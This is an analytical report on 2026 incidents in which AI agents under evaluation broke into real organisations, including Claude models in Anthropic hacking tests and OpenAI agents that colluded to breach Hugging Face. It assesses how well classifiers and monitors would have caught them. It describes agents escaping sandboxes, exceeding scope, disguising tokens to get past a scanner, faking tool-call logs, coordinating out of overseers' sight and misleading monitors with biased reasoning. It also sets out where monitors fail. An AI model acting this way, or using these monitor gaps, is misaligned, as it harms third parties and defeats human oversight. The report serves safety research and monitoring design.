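In the first seven months of 2026, four Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organizations. Each was working on a capture-the-flag task in one of Anthropic's hacking evaluations. Irregular, a testing company, had built the environments, and the prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). As usual in such tests, the models ran without cyber misuse classifiers.

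In September, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught three of these break-ins, and it reported the results in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Most published tests of blocking classifiers use invented attacks or minor mishaps, but this one used transcripts of serious intrusions that models carried out over many hours.

### What the models did

| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
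|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Planned to plant a software package that its fictional target would install | Published malware that 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target | Downloaded user records and chat histories, and deleted an account | It lost access to the company's system |
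| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable by mistake | Took administrator access to a third party's machine and collected passwords | It used up its token budget |

The four incidents comprise seven runs because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope, so neither the agent nor a monitor that read the prompt had written limits to go by.

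The Mythos 5 incident worries Anthropic most. The model had read that an employee of the fictional company would periodically install a Python package whose name nobody had yet registered on PyPI, the public package repository. It decided to register the name and fill the package with malicious code. To open a PyPI account it needed an email address, and it took hundreds of actions to look for an email provider, a phone number and, briefly, money to pay for the number. At one point it noted that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it concluded that it was probably in a simulation.

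In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind, and it now attributes the attacks partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Biased reasoning is a particular problem for monitoring because a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may accept the same bad argument.

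### A classifier that ends the task

The blocking classifier that Anthropic announced on 31 August ends the task and alerts a person when it detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access in a test environment. It also looks for aggressive probing of the environment.

This classifier's task is easier than judging whether an attack is authorized. Attack commands are normal in a capture-the-flag task, but an agent in a sealed environment should never reach the public internet, whatever it concludes about its targets. The first sign of internet access may appear only in a tool call's result, after the first connection has happened, but the classifier could still block the next call.

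Anthropic's timelines suggest that this would often have been early enough. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at action 30 and published the malware at around action 1,400. The internal research model found its target dead at action 486 and began breaking into other systems at around action 770. Opus 4.7 left much less time. It found the real company at around action 1,816 and was downloading the email addresses of the company's users about 25 actions later.

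Internet access is not a useful warning sign in a test that requires it. AISI deliberately enabled it in the tests where Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond their permitted scope. A monitor for such a test must be told which targets are allowed. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors this information and to end any run that violates the scope. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic has promised only to work with testers to find out whether they can detect and stop violations reliably.

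Auto mode lets the agent continue after a block. This makes sense for a coding agent that still has legitimate work to do, but a model in a broken capture-the-flag task may have no legitimate way to finish. In one experiment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points close to its harmful actions, after adding a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of the reruns when this message was the last thing in its context. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the message, and in 40% when three turns did. The other two models showed the same pattern.

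A classifier's refusal is also a message in the transcript, so its influence may fade in the same way. Auto mode can refuse again if the agent tries again, but only if it detects the new attempt. Ending the task avoids this problem.

It also gives the agent a way out that these environments lacked. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort as soon as it realized its target was unreachable, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented this. It tried seven more times before the run ended. In another experiment, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns in every rerun from the point where it discovered its target was down.

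The alert also lets a person fix the environment before it causes more harm. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. If the runs did not overlap, an alert during the first could have prevented the other three attacks.

The drawback is that a false alarm here could discard more than a day of work. Persistence is also part of what makes a model good at hacking, and the most persistent runs may be the most likely to trigger the classifier. If it often cut those runs short, Anthropic might underestimate what its model can do.

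### The version for training

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. During the pause, Anthropic built a similar classifier for these environments, "modified to avoid incentivizing the model to evade this new monitoring". It has not published the modification.

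Suppose a task scores 1 if the model solves it and 0 if it fails, and the model's average score is 0.6. Training makes behaviour that scores above the average more likely and behaviour that scores below it less likely. If the classifier catches an escape attempt and ends the task, the score is 0, so training discourages what the model did.

The model can improve its score by no longer trying to escape, or by escaping in a way the classifier doesn't detect. An undetected escape that solves the task scores 1, the same as an honest solution, so training encourages both equally. After many rounds, the model could still be escaping in ways the classifier no longer detects.

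One option is to leave blocked attempts out of training, so that the model receives no penalty that could teach it where the classifier's boundary lies. This would only partly solve the problem, because undetected escapes would still score 1. The more thorough solution is to remove tasks that reward escaping or cheating. During a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its training environments, including broken tasks and tasks that rewarded cheating. At the end of August, some high-risk environments were still paused for human review, and others until the classifier was updated.

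The same concern applies to monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Anthropic tries not to let training scores depend on this text, because a model could learn to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic found that several configuration errors had made scores depend on it in a fraction of its training runs.

Some experimental evidence suggests that flawed training can make a model evade oversight. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could score well by cheating. In simulations, the model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. The experiment did not train the model against a blocking classifier, so it provides only indirect evidence about that risk.

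Another approach is to train the model to stop whether or not a classifier would have caught it. Anthropic makes some training tasks impossible and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. In simulated tests, an experimental version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

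### The results of the replay

Anthropic replayed the recorded transcripts through its monitors and counted what they flagged. It left the Opus 4.6 incident out of its tests of the cyber misuse classifiers and auto mode.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New blocking classifier | Caught "reliably"; no rate given | Caught "reliably"; no rate given | Caught "reliably"; no rate given |
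| Cyber misuse classifiers, with the prompt | Triggered within 7,000 tokens | Triggered within 7,000 tokens | Triggered within 7,000 tokens |
| Cyber misuse classifiers, actions only | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied |
| Post-hoc monitor, with chain of thought | About 1% of actions flagged | Caught through the model's own words | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack |
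| Post-hoc monitor, without chain of thought | About 50% of actions flagged | Apparently not caught | Not reported |

The percentages in different rows are not comparable because the monitors have different effects. One flag from a cyber misuse classifier ends the session, so 40% is far more than enough. Auto mode stops only the actions it denies, and the post-hoc monitor doesn't stop any.

### Misuse classifiers that recognized hacking

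Anthropic tested the cyber misuse classifiers for Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. All of them triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of every transcript, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. The classifiers would have prevented the break-ins by stopping the exercise before the models had done anything wrong.

Anthropic scored the models' actions without the prompt to find out whether their behaviour would also have triggered the classifiers. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the public internet, when it was still attacking its intended target. This shows that the classifiers detect hacking, but not that they can distinguish a real victim from a simulated one.

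These scores may also have depended on the prompt. Anthropic describes them as probe scores. Although the probe did not score the prompt, the activations it read for each later action would carry information about the prompt if it was still in the model's context. Anthropic does not report whether it removed the prompt.

For an ordinary user, the classifiers only need to recognize hacking, since the policy blocks this kind of work anyway. Anthropic concludes that such an attack would be very difficult to carry out with Claude while these classifiers are running. That is plausible for someone who describes the attack openly, as these prompts did, but the replay did not include anyone trying to disguise an attack. It also provides little evidence about approved security testers, who work under relaxed classifiers.

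### Auto mode and the attack that looked like an exercise

Auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions. Anthropic also did a small number of reruns that continued from a block. In these, the model often tried to get around the block with a similar action, changed in fairly simple ways, and auto mode blocked that too. Mythos 5 did not try to attack the classifier itself. Anthropic expects that auto mode would have stopped the model in most cases, but says it did not test enough to know how often the model would have succeeded.

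Opus 4.7, by contrast, generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block and went back to exploring, without attacking anyone new. Another experiment suggests that Opus 4.7 already knew the company was real but assumed it had permission, and that a block corrected that assumption. In unmodified reruns, it interacted with the real company's system 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed this (67%). A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, nearly all of it limited to reading, and an explicit ban in a user message reduced it to zero.

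In the replay of the internal research model's break-in, auto mode would have denied only 7% of actions. Anthropic suggests this was because the transcript looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block. The model believed that the neighbouring systems were targets set up for other competitors. The main evidence against this was a real company's name, which appeared as the model worked through those systems' applications. Auto mode's classifier does not normally receive tool results, so it would probably have missed the name unless a command also contained it.

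In the few reruns where auto mode blocked the internal model, the model rarely continued the attack. The blocks seemed to work, so auto mode's weakness was in recognizing the attack.

Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to be able to carry out such an attack without the user's knowledge, because auto mode limits repeated denials. Even the internal model might have reached the limit of 20 denials in total, since blocking 7% of its roughly 1,330 actions would mean about 93 denials. But this safeguard works only if the user is present and recognizes the problem. Someone who had set up a hacking exercise might approve an action that looked like part of it.

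Anthropic does not report whether auto mode would have denied the few actions that mattered most, such as uploading the malware. Denying one of those could stop a break-in even if the classifier denied only 7% of actions overall, and a classifier that denied 66% could still allow the upload.

### Reasoning that misled the post-hoc monitor

The post-hoc monitor was Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions, followed by a second filter. It is meant mainly to detect sabotage, but also to catch unusually reckless behaviour. In the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged about 1% of actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5's reasoning kept describing the environment as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions.

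Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted only three results (about 1%) that way. It described 72% as part of the simulation, and for the rest it did not address whether the system was real. The model could therefore recognize evidence of a real system, but not in the context of what it had already decided to do. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning receives much of that context.

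This supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's reasoning from auto mode's classifier, which would have denied 66% of the same model's actions. But that decision may not explain the difference, because the two monitors also use different instructions and models.

A test by AISI found a similar effect in OpenAI's models. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored transcripts where GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it had only the record of actions, and 51% when it also had the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not publish the number of transcripts or explain why the monitor did worse with the chain of thought. AISI has warned that models from the same family may share blind spots, which could also have affected Anthropic's replay, where one Claude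 model monitored another.

However, removing the reasoning is not always better. With Opus 4.7, the monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack even though it could read the reasoning, in which the model openly described the company's users as real. With the internal research model, the monitor caught the incident only because the model eventually noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it in its reasoning. The actions and results alone apparently did not trigger the monitor.

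Other runs might have contained no such admission for the monitor to find. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognized the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases.

A developer could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and raise an alert if either version flags something. This would have caught the incidents in all three transcripts, but it would also cost about twice as much and produce more false alarms. Anthropic has not reported testing this combination, but it is working to make its monitoring less vulnerable to biased reasoning. In the meantime, it has added another classifier to review its internal use of Claude, with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

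It might eventually be possible to check a model's reasoning against its activations. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into written descriptions to examine 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the descriptions included signs that the environment was real, but the model's text did not. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the descriptions sometimes include made-up content.

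### What the replay can and cannot establish

Of the four monitors, only the new blocking classifier could have stopped these break-ins while still allowing the evaluations to run. Anthropic does not use auto mode or its cyber misuse classifiers in hacking evaluations because they flag too much. Its July claim that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour was largely correct, but those safeguards were not practical for these tests.

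Yet the new classifier is the only monitor for which Anthropic has published no figures. Anthropic built it already knowing what the models had done, so it would be surprising if the classifier missed these incidents. The Opus 4.6 incident might have been a fairer test, since Anthropic found it later, in August, but Anthropic does not report a separate result for that incident.

Anthropic could also have tested the new classifier on transcripts from simulated tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. In those tasks, Anthropic recorded escape attempts in 59% of runs with Mythos 5, 15% with Opus 5 and none with Mythos 5.1. It could have published the share of escape attempts the classifier caught and how often the classifier flagged runs without one.

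The false-positive rate matters a lot because break-ins are rare. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found break-ins in six. If a classifier had ended one in a thousand of the runs without a break-in, it would have stopped 141 of them. Some of those might have contained lesser escape attempts that were worth stopping, but without published error rates, nobody outside the company can estimate how many of the stops would have been mistakes.

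The rates for the production classifiers also lack a comparison with ordinary exercises. Opus 4.7 took about 2,070 actions, the first 1,800 or so on its intended target. Anthropic does not specify whether auto mode's 55% covers the whole transcript or only the attack on the real company. If it covers the whole transcript, auto mode would have denied about 1,140 actions. At most 260 of these could have come after the model found the real company, so auto mode would also have denied nearly half of the actions in the legitimate exercise. If the 55% covers only the attack, it would be much better evidence that auto mode could identify the break-in.

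A replay also differs from a live run because the recorded transcripts contain hundreds of actions that would never have happened if a classifier had blocked an earlier one. After a block, the model might have stopped or found a method that was new to the classifier. The reruns after a block address this only partly, because there were few of them, they started from a context already full of harmful actions, and those that continued for several turns used tool results made up by another Claude model.

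Finally, Anthropic evaluated its own safeguards and has an interest in showing that they work. It also relied heavily on language models to classify what its models wrote. But it published results that reflect badly on the safeguards, including the 7% for auto mode and the 1% for its post-hoc monitor, so selective reporting is less of a concern for those two figures. The claim of "reliably" deserves more caution because Anthropic gave no figure for it. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar claim about AISI's incident, saying that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

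### Independent evidence

AISI has independently confirmed part of Anthropic's explanation, but not its figures for the monitors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in AISI's own incident, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations. To investigate why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

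Mythos 5 again frequently argued, without good reason, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was strongest in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, which is consistent with what happened to Anthropic's post-hoc monitor.

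METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, is separately investigating the four Claude incidents. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

Two other METR publications from the same period do not fill this gap. One is a short assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which relied entirely on the August report it was reviewing. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although METR says that it made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change. METR's other publication, from 5 November, concerns how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research and is separate from the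 investigation of the break-ins, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outside researchers can check some of the results by running their own monitors on it, with and without the model's reasoning. In July, Anthropic said it could not release the other transcripts at that time, to protect the affected organizations. The internal research model's transcript would be especially useful because auto mode did worst on it.

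## The Hugging Face break-in and the monitoring of action sequences at OpenAI

In Anthropic's replay, each transcript recorded a break-in from beginning to end. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and each agent's transcript recorded only part of the attack. A classifier that judges one call by one agent has even less information. OpenAI now relies more on monitors that examine long stretches of an agent's work. It had already introduced one for a model that caused trouble on its own.

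### A model that kept trying

The model could work unattended for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. During an internal test, it worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found an improvement. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions instead, which asked for a pull request on a public GitHub repository. The sandbox was meant to prevent this, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness and found one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models had given up at this point.

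OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by a Claude model.

A classifier given the Slack instruction could have identified the upload as a violation. In a second case, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions from the servers that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked one attempt because it detected an access token. The model then disguised the token to get around the scanner, and said so both to the user and in its chain of thought. A filter that checked only the second command would let it through, but a monitor that also had the first attempt and the explanation could detect the evasion.

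### Pausing a session partway through

OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored limited access with a new monitor. The monitor reads the whole session as it develops and checks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

The disadvantage of monitoring sequences is that the more steps a monitor needs to recognize one, the more of the plan has already run. This matters little if the early steps are only preparation, but a lot if one of them publishes a secret.

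To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. OpenAI did not report a catch rate or false-positive rate. The model did not always attempt the same actions in the reruns, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

OpenAI describes three of the misses. In one, the model started a second copy of Codex with the sandbox and approvals turned off, although the job did not require this. In another, when a resource was missing, it began logging in to its user's other machines, then tried to log in to other employees' machines. In the third, it issued a command to kill every process on its machine that it had permission to kill, but the command timed out without running.

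"Low severity" seems to describe how these cases turned out more than what the model tried to do. The third did no damage only because the command failed. A classifier has to judge each call before its outcome is known, so it should probably block all three.

### How 1,200 isolated agents came to cooperate

OpenAI published its account of this monitor on 20 July, the same day it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent must use a specified vulnerability to capture a flag. Some of these tasks are probably impossible, and 198 have never been solved by any model.

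The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other, but they shared a service for installing software packages. Some discovered that they could use it to leave messages for other agents. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed in these messages, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

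The agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could simply have submitted their flags.

The agents divided up the work. One found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Later it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to build on this. Another agent was the first to run its own commands on the servers. The agents eventually gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

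A classifier that knew the scope of the task could have recognized a command aimed at Hugging Face as a violation. The supporting work was harder to notice, because an agent that posted a message or tested a shared tool might never contact Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group, so their actions made little sense to anyone who knew only the original assignment.

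The agents' reasoning was more revealing, as METR found that they recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined because they thought it would help the board's research. A monitor could therefore have detected the attack by reading one agent's whole transcript, without combining the transcripts of all 700. This would not work for an agent that carried out a small assignment without learning or mentioning its purpose.

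### Alerts that did not stop the evaluation

No classifier could block the agents' tool calls because OpenAI had turned off its cyber misuse classifiers, as is usual in such tests. The agents also ran without Auto-review or the system prompts used in OpenAI's products. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring focused on employees' use of coding agents and did not cover this evaluation. Network controls could block connections, and they stopped one agent, but it found another way out. A security tool monitored the infrastructure for suspicious activity and alerted staff, who had to decide whether to intervene.

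| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Used a message board and reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | After an alert, staff found the message board but advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service, having taken administrator control of it | Staff took it offline and fixed several weaknesses; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
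| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and collected credentials | No alert reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No alert reported |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert led staff to begin stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and informed Hugging Face |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's systems. OpenAI staff linked it to the break-in when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them.

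The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, so poor detection was not the only failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing and failing to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incidents did not realize in early July how important the message board was.

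The delay may also have affected the model's behaviour. The internal research model was in training while agents had access to an unintended message board and the internet. OpenAI later found a rise in out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure, and a sharp rise in the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication between agents, in training runs that contributed to this model. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, which can reinforce it even if it does no damage at the time.

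### What the missing safeguards might have caught

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its products would have detected the incident. Its misuse classifiers would have flagged the high-risk responses in ExploitGym, but they would have done so because ExploitGym consists of hacking. They would have interfered with the evaluation itself, as Anthropic's classifiers would have.

In preliminary experiments, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tested. OpenAI does not say how many transcripts it tested or how many harmless actions Auto-review would also have flagged. METR thinks the misuse classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not investigate the safeguards, so nobody outside OpenAI has checked these claims.

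Blocking most dangerous actions may not be enough when agents share what they find. Suppose a reviewer stops 99.3% of attacks, the best recall OpenAI has reported for Auto-review, and 700 agents each make one attempt. On average, about five attempts would succeed, and a single stolen credential posted on the message board could help all the other agents. Because most of the agents were copies of one model, their attempts would not be independent, and the reviewer might stop nearly all of them or repeatedly miss the same trick.

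Some agents also learned to fake the record of their tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). All the cases it found were small tests, and the steps that set up the deception remained visible. But a classifier that approved the displayed command would not have checked the one that ran, and a monitor reading the transcript later could miss that command too.

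OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors receive. This may mean that the logs accurately recorded what the tools returned, including faked output. Otherwise, OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with METR's finding.

METR encountered another weakness of automated review when it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. The model's analyses often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent being studied. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The first reviewing model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second model's review suggested that the concern might be overstated, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

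### A monitor with several stages

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, when, according to OpenAI, new safety and security requirements were in place. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

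The new monitor works in stages because reading everything closely would cost too much. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, which covers a post OpenAI published on 29 October, describes the stages as follows.

| Stage | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | The model's internal activity | Pass anything suspicious to the next stage, along with a random 5% of the rest |
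| Reviewer model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Looks for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations |
| Investigating agent | All available transcripts of the agent's work and the purpose of the evaluation | Reconstructs events, and can run code in isolation to check evidence |

The random sample is a useful check on the probes, because each harmful case found in it suggests that the probes missed about 20 in total. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and employees' Codex use skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model.

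For this activity, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. At OpenAI, a "turn" usually means everything from a request to the final answer. If it means that here, a short job could finish before the first review. OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor surfacing a problem. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed, the monitor pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Under this rule, the staff who investigated the alert of 27 June would have had to stop the evaluation, because the alert was correct.

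With a review every 30 minutes, these limits allow up to 90 minutes between an action and a pause. On 11 July, agents took 29 minutes to go from uploading a malicious file to sharing Hugging Face's credentials on the message board. The monitor could easily be too slow to interrupt that sequence, so it has to catch the agents earlier, while they are escaping or preparing.

When OpenAI replayed the incident, its expanded monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This suggests that the system would have given OpenAI plenty of time to stop the evaluation.

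However, the result depends on which escape OpenAI counted. Its technical report puts the agents' first successful connection to the public internet just after midnight on 8 July, three days before the breach. The alert in the replay seems to have followed a later escape, on the night of 9 July. OpenAI also built the expanded system after studying this breach, so the monitor may do worse on an unfamiliar incident.

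Continuous monitoring of this kind is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

### The September training incident

In September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in OpenAI's network filtering and reached the internet. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the model was still running, according to Business Today.

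In July, the alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluation came more than 11 days after the agents first connected to the internet. The September response was far faster, but the model still reached the internet before the monitor raised an alert. A check that blocked the connection itself would have prevented this if it had detected what the model was doing. The network filter was supposed to block such connections, and the monitor was useful because it did not depend on the filter working.

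### Proposals for monitoring during training

On 29 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration because it does not expect to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power soon. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines do not cover models that employees or customers use.

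The guidelines call for live monitoring with high recall, and for serious alerts to page a person and pause the run automatically. An automatic pause avoids the decision that went wrong on 27 June, but it also means that each false alarm could halt an expensive training run.

OpenAI also recommends storing transcripts where nobody can alter them. This would stop an agent from deleting evidence, which some agents in the July incident wanted to do. It would not expose a tool call that was false when the system recorded it, so investigators would also need records from the network or the machine.

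Like Anthropic, OpenAI wants to keep the chain of thought out of training scores, and it recommends hiding the chain of thought from automated graders. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors when pushed to in tests.

By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should train frontier models without any live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes isolated machines and networks, which the company tests by having its strongest models try to escape or contact agents they should not be able to reach. Isolation makes monitoring easier during training, because any internet connection is a violation whatever the agent's reason for making it. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, but employees' agents often need outside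 access, so the monitor still has to infer what a series of permitted actions is meant to achieve.

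## Reviewing transcripts after the fact

Post-hoc monitoring lets a company review old transcripts when it learns of a new kind of failure. It happens too late to interrupt an agent, which a monitor that reads the agent's work live can sometimes do. In 2026, Anthropic used post-hoc monitoring to supervise agents inside the company, and then to find out how often its models had broken into real systems.

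### How a review pipeline works

A large AI company produces far more transcripts than people can read. A typical pipeline first runs a check that uses little compute, then passes anything suspicious to a stronger model, and sends people only the transcripts that still look suspicious. Later stages can remove false alarms, but they cannot recover a harmful transcript that an earlier stage dropped. If the first stage keeps 90% of the harmful transcripts, the second keeps 80% of those, and people recognize 90% of the ones they receive, the pipeline finds about 65% of all harmful transcripts.

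Anthropic described its own pipeline in a Risk Report published in August 2026, which covers February to mid-July. Two Claude models read samples of the company's internal traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, gives the sampling rates.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with chain of thought, from common agent harnesses | Opus 4.6, reading only the output | All |
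| Output with chain of thought and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6, reading only the output | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding harnesses | Opus 4.8, reading the prompt and the output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8, reading the prompt and the output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Opus 4.8, reading the prompt and the output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The monitor with full coverage has the least information. It reads what the agent wrote but not the prompt, so it often cannot compare an action with what the user asked for. The better-informed monitor reads only 25% of calls, but it sees more than 25% of the text because each new request to a model contains the earlier conversation. One sampled call late in a session can therefore reveal much of what came before, which is presumably why about half of the text from agent harnesses reaches that monitor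 at some point.

A second stage then filters out false positives and passes about 50 transcripts a week to Anthropic researchers, who can also make mistakes. In a separate review of its training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

Anthropic concedes that the pipeline does not cover all agent use and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It omitted the details from the public report to keep them out of search engines and training data, where a future model might learn them. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the pipeline in February and March and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them, according to rud.is.

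OpenAI reviews its own employees' coding agents more thoroughly. Its reviewer model reads all of the employees' Codex work instead of a sample.

Snowflake, a data company that plans to sell a similar two-stage system, reports that in one trial the system examined about 12,000 transcripts from engineers and flagged three people. One flag was correct, because an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled network scanning. Snowflake now runs the system on about 18,000 transcripts a day and reports that it flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36 a day.

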